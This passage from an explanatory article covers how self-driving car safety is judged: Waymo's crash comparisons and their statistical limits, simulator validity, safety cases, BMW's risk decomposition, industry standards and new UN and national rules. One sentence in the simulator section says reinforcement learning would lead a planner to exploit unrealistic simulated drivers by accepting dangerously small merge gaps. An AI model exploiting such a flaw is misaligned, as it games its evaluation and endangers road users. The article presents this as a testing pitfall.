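The human rates come from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles on streets other than freeways. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This adjustment matters because the human rate of serious-injury crashes is almost four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo also raises the human rate for all injuries, because a federal estimate suggests that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

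The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* describes several objections from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group. One is that Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, so fewer people can get hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved in a crash, and that airbags deploy in empty cars too. The group also points out that Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2023, far more than Waymo has ever driven. This objection is weaker, because the comparison's precision depends mainly on how many crashes Waymo's cars have had rather than their share of national traffic.

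A stronger objection, which Quartz (2026) attributes to analysts, is that the data cover only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo's cities also get little or no snow, and its comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

The figures for single cities can also mislead. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but it has driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would average about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time by chance.

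The comparison is also with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, while regulators increasingly use a careful driver as their standard. Nobody knows how many miles careful drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. But to match Waymo, their injury crash rate would have to be 5.6 times lower than average. The fact that Waymo's cars are newer explains little of the difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

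The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers on these streets is therefore strong, but it is weaker for particular kinds of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, but it had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 169. These counts include crashes in which another driver ran into the Waymo car.

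### New software and new cities

The 3/n formula assumes that the crash rate stays the same for all n miles. Waymo's total combines many software releases, because dividing the miles among them would make each estimate less precise. The total is a fair measure of the service's past record, but the next passenger will ride with the latest release, which may have a different crash rate.

Waymo's cars had driven just over 220 million miles by March 2026 and covered about 50 million more in the following three months. If a release stays in use for three months and only its own miles count, Waymo could conclude from a record of no fatal crashes only that the release has fewer than 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is five times the human rate. A new fault that causes one fatal crash per 50 million miles would by itself make the car more dangerous than the average driver, but there would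 be a 37% chance that it caused no fatal crash in those three months.

Less serious crashes provide an earlier warning. If a release doubled the rate of injury crashes, Waymo would have about 67 in three months instead of 34, too large a difference to be explained by chance. They give this warning only for faults that also cause minor crashes. A car that fails to recognise stationary lorries on fast roads might have few crashes, most of them severe.

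Miles already driven are good evidence about a new release or city only if nothing important has changed. A new release introduced the school bus fault in August 2025, so miles driven before then could not have revealed it. A driving record from Phoenix is weak evidence of how a car will drive on snow, however many miles it covers.

### A simulator can be right about one planner and wrong about another

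Simulation lets developers test a software release over millions of miles before anyone rides in a car running it. The results are useful only if simulated road users behave like real ones, and how realistically they behave can depend on which planner is driving the simulated car.

Suppose a self-driving car merges at 15 m/s in front of a car travelling at 20 m/s. The driver behind has to slow down by 5 m/s. With a reaction time of ρ seconds and braking of b m/s², the gap shrinks by

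5ρ + 5² / 2b

metres before the speeds match. If the simulated drivers react faster and brake harder than real ones, they need a much smaller gap:

| | Reaction time | Braking | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driver | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 4.6 m |
| Real driver | 1.5 s | 4 m/s² | 10.6 m |

A cautious planner that merges only into gaps of 20 metres or more has no collisions in simulation or on the road. Engineers who compare the simulated and road results will conclude that the simulator is accurate. If a new planner accepts gaps of 8 metres, it will still have no collisions in simulation, but on the road the drivers behind will hit it. Reinforcement learning in this simulator would encourage such merges, because they save time and cause no simulated crashes.

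Simulated images can cause the same problem. The way fog looks doesn't affect a planner that receives a list of objects, but it can change the output of one that receives camera images, as Ghalan and colleagues found with their steering networks.

When the planner changes substantially, engineers have to check the simulator again, ideally by running the new planner through the same manoeuvres in simulation and on a test track. The UN's new rules for automated driving require virtual test tools to meet "strict credibility criteria", according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026).

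Simulation results also depend on which scenes are chosen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that it would avoid many human mistakes. But the scenes all come from human crashes, so the study can't show whether the software fails in situations that people handle easily.

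### Why a good average is not enough

Mobileye argues that a car can be safer than people on average and still pose unreasonable risks, which its developer must remove. Suppose a self-driving car seriously injures 10 people over a distance in which human drivers would seriously injure 100. The car is ten times as safe, but if five of the ten are children it hit while passing stopped school buses, and a simple rule would have prevented this, most people would call that risk unreasonable.

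Such risks are also hard to see in an average. If Waymo's cars had encountered a cable hanging across the lane once every 50 million miles and injured someone each time, that would account for about five of their roughly 183 injury crashes. Avoiding all five would have raised the overall reduction from 82.1% to 82.6%.

Waiting until every risk is gone would also lead to deaths. Waymo cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which modelled different dates for introducing self-driving cars and found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it doesn't justify leaving a known danger in place when it is easy to fix. The decision is harder when the remedy has serious drawbacks, as with driving past every parked car slowly enough to stop for a hidden child.

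Before each release, Waymo uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are "safe enough". It doesn't treat its crash record as proof that they are.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a broad claim, such as "this car poses no unreasonable risk in Phoenix", and divides it into smaller claims that engineers can support. For passing the double-parked van, part of it might look like this:

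| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The checker rejects any path less than 0.7 metres from the van | Formal proof of the checker's code |
| Perception locates the van's edge to within 10 centimetres | Measurements on roads and test tracks |
| 0.7 metres is enough if a door opens | Door sizes and crash data |
| The company will notice if these claims stop being true | Monitoring of cars in service |

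A formal proof can be part of a safety case, but it supports only some of the claims. The proof's assumptions become further claims, which usually need statistical evidence.

*Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) proposes judging the argument from the bottom up, by examining how well the evidence supports each claim. This can reveal weak evidence, but it will miss a hazard that nobody wrote a claim about.

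Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company uses to decide whether it is ready to update safety-relevant software, expand into a new area or introduce a new vehicle. The criteria cover whether the system meets its requirements, performs well in the intended place, keeps known risks low and has monitoring that can detect new ones. Waymo combines measurements with expert judgement because it considers no single measure sufficient. An internal steering committee and safety board oversee the decision and compare the remaining risk with targets set in advance.

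This process addresses the weakness of old mileage because engineers must make a new argument for each major change. But the same company sets the targets, collects the evidence and approves the release. Waymo notes that the industry has not agreed on how to make such a case. An outside reviewer would need to see the targets and the results, not just the list of criteria.

### How BMW avoided the "approval trap"

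BMW's Personal Pilot L3 lets the driver look away in traffic jams, but the driver has to take over when prompted. Werling and colleagues explain how BMW made the safety argument behind the system's approval. They wanted to avoid what they call the "approval trap", in which a company builds a car first and then tries to show it is safe by driving it.

BMW's minimum requirement is a positive risk balance, which means that using the system must lower the average risk. For each level of injury, the rule is

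k · (system's injury rate) < (human injury rate)

where k is a safety factor greater than 1. In the paper's illustrative figures, a billion hours of human driving in such traffic cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths, or 1.5 per 10 million hours. By the 3/n formula, showing that the system does no worse would take 20 million hours without a severe injury or death. For deaths alone it would take 300 million hours.

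BMW instead breaks the risk into parts. For a sudden event, such as another car cutting in,

injury rate = (events per hour) × (chance of a wrong response) × (chance of a collision) × (chance of injury)

Suppose another car cuts in front of the driverless car once every ten hours, and the system responds too late to one in 100,000 of these cut-ins. If 30% of late responses lead to a collision and 1% of those collisions cause severe injury, there would be three severe injuries per billion hours of driving, which is 2% of the human rate. Customer cars can supply data on how often other drivers cut in, while accident statistics and crash simulations show how likely injuries are.

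The hard part is showing that the system responds too late only once in 100,000 cut-ins. Testing this directly would take 300,000 cut-ins without a late response, or 3 million hours of driving. Redundancy reduces the data needed, as in BMW's example of three sensors that vote. Engineers use the components' failure rates in simulations that randomly combine traffic, weather and component failures. They add up the risk from all hazardous scenarios and compare the total with the limit. A sensitivity analysis shows whether they should improve a component or collect more data about it.

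They can also remove a hazard by restricting where the system operates. The example system in the paper does not drive in rain or through roadworks. Werling and colleagues point out that this can also make the target stricter, because human drivers may have fewer crashes in the easier conditions that remain.

BMW's risk calculation leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the system can't prevent, while Waymo's comparison includes every crash regardless of fault. The companies' results therefore can't be compared directly.

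BMW's method works best when engineers can measure each component separately and agree on what counts as a failure. Missing a pedestrian is clearly a failure, but engineers may disagree about whether a learned planner was right to merge. An end-to-end model also has fewer separate parts to measure, so its developer has to rely more on testing the whole car. BMW only had to list the hazards of following motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, which is far easier than listing those of city driving. Even so, Werling and colleagues know of no method that guarantees a complete list.

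### What the industry standards require

Werling and colleagues also explain why the main car industry standards don't solve this problem. ISO 26262 covers hardware faults and software bugs, which for a learned planner means faults in the computer and the code that runs the network. Engineers rate each hazard by how often the situation arises, how severe the harm could be and whether the driver could control the car, and the standard requires stricter engineering for worse hazards. But it assumes that the intended behaviour is safe, so hitting a pothole at full speed does not count as a malfunction if nobody has required the car to slow down for potholes.

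ISO 21448 covers bad decisions and perception errors that occur when everything works as designed. Developers have to look for scenarios that trigger such behaviour, reduce the risk and keep monitoring after release. It fits a learned planner better, because the network can run correctly and still choose a dangerous path. For cars that drive without supervision, the standard recommends turning an acceptable risk for the whole car into targets for its parts, but Werling and colleagues find it vague about how to do this.

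ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to machine learning and shifts attention from the code to the training data and development tools. It assumes that engineers have already given the network a measurable target, such as a maximum error rate, so someone must first decide what counts as a planning error and how many errors are acceptable.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the complete autonomous vehicle. For a learned planner, this includes evidence about its training data, its performance in unusual situations and the measurements that will show whether the case still holds on the road. The standard sets no pass mark for driving, and none of the four standards requires a formal proof that a planner always drives safely.

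### What the law requires

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes the two parallel texts that contain them. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for countries such as the US, China and Canada, which each decide whether to adopt it.

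Both texts require cars to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". A manufacturer needs a safety case, an audited safety management system, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. Once the cars are in service, it must report critical events promptly and submit safety data every year. In session minutes published in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, audits and reports than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

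The rules also assume that a car's software does not learn on the road in ways that change its driving. A learned planner therefore has to stay as the manufacturer tested it until the manufacturer releases an update. Otherwise, each car could gradually become a different system from the one in the safety case.

The UN regulation is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News expected it to take effect sooner, in about a month.

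The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets EU rules for fully automated vehicles. Because the systems are so complex, it requires manufacturers to supplement the tests with documents showing that a car poses no unreasonable safety risks. In *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN regulation to its approval system soon.

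In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise self-driving vehicles. The Act requires safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it leaves the detailed evidence requirements to later regulations. In 2025, the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

In the US, manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, none of which specifically covered automated driving as of May 2026. Companies must report crashes, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked for public comment on the draft UN template, which the US can adopt in full, in part or not at all. The agency is also considering adding a chapter on safety cases to its voluntary guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

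China has gone further in making its rules binding, and its first mandatory standard for these systems takes effect on 1 July 2027. *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that manufacturers must submit a full set of safety documents before launching a model, and that regulators can regularly review how manufacturers manage safety. The car must be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive driver. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* adds that third parties must confirm the results with simulation, track and road tests.

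None of these rules demands a formal proof. This table compares what they require instead:

| Rules | Safety case | Tests of automated driving | Monitoring in service | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approval authority |
| EU regulation of 2022 | Documents showing no unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | Approval authority |
| UK Act of 2024 | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Yes | Government |
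| US federal rules | No | No | Crash reports | Manufacturer certifies its own cars |
| Chinese standard (from July 2027) | Yes | Yes, with third-party tests | Yes | Regulator |

China is also working on rules that concern learned planners more directly. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, lists draft guidance from November 2026 on developing end-to-end models and testing cars that use them. A draft traffic law would require every type of automated vehicle to pass a test of whether it follows traffic rules. Such a test could catch a planner that rolls through stop signs, but it would cover only the situations the testers chose.

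The UN rules will probably change too. The motoring federation FIA calls them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). In November 2026, seven parties, including the US, China and the EU, proposed at least two rounds of amendments, with the last drafts due by January 2029. One idea from the European Commission, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, which could include events like the San Francisco power cut.
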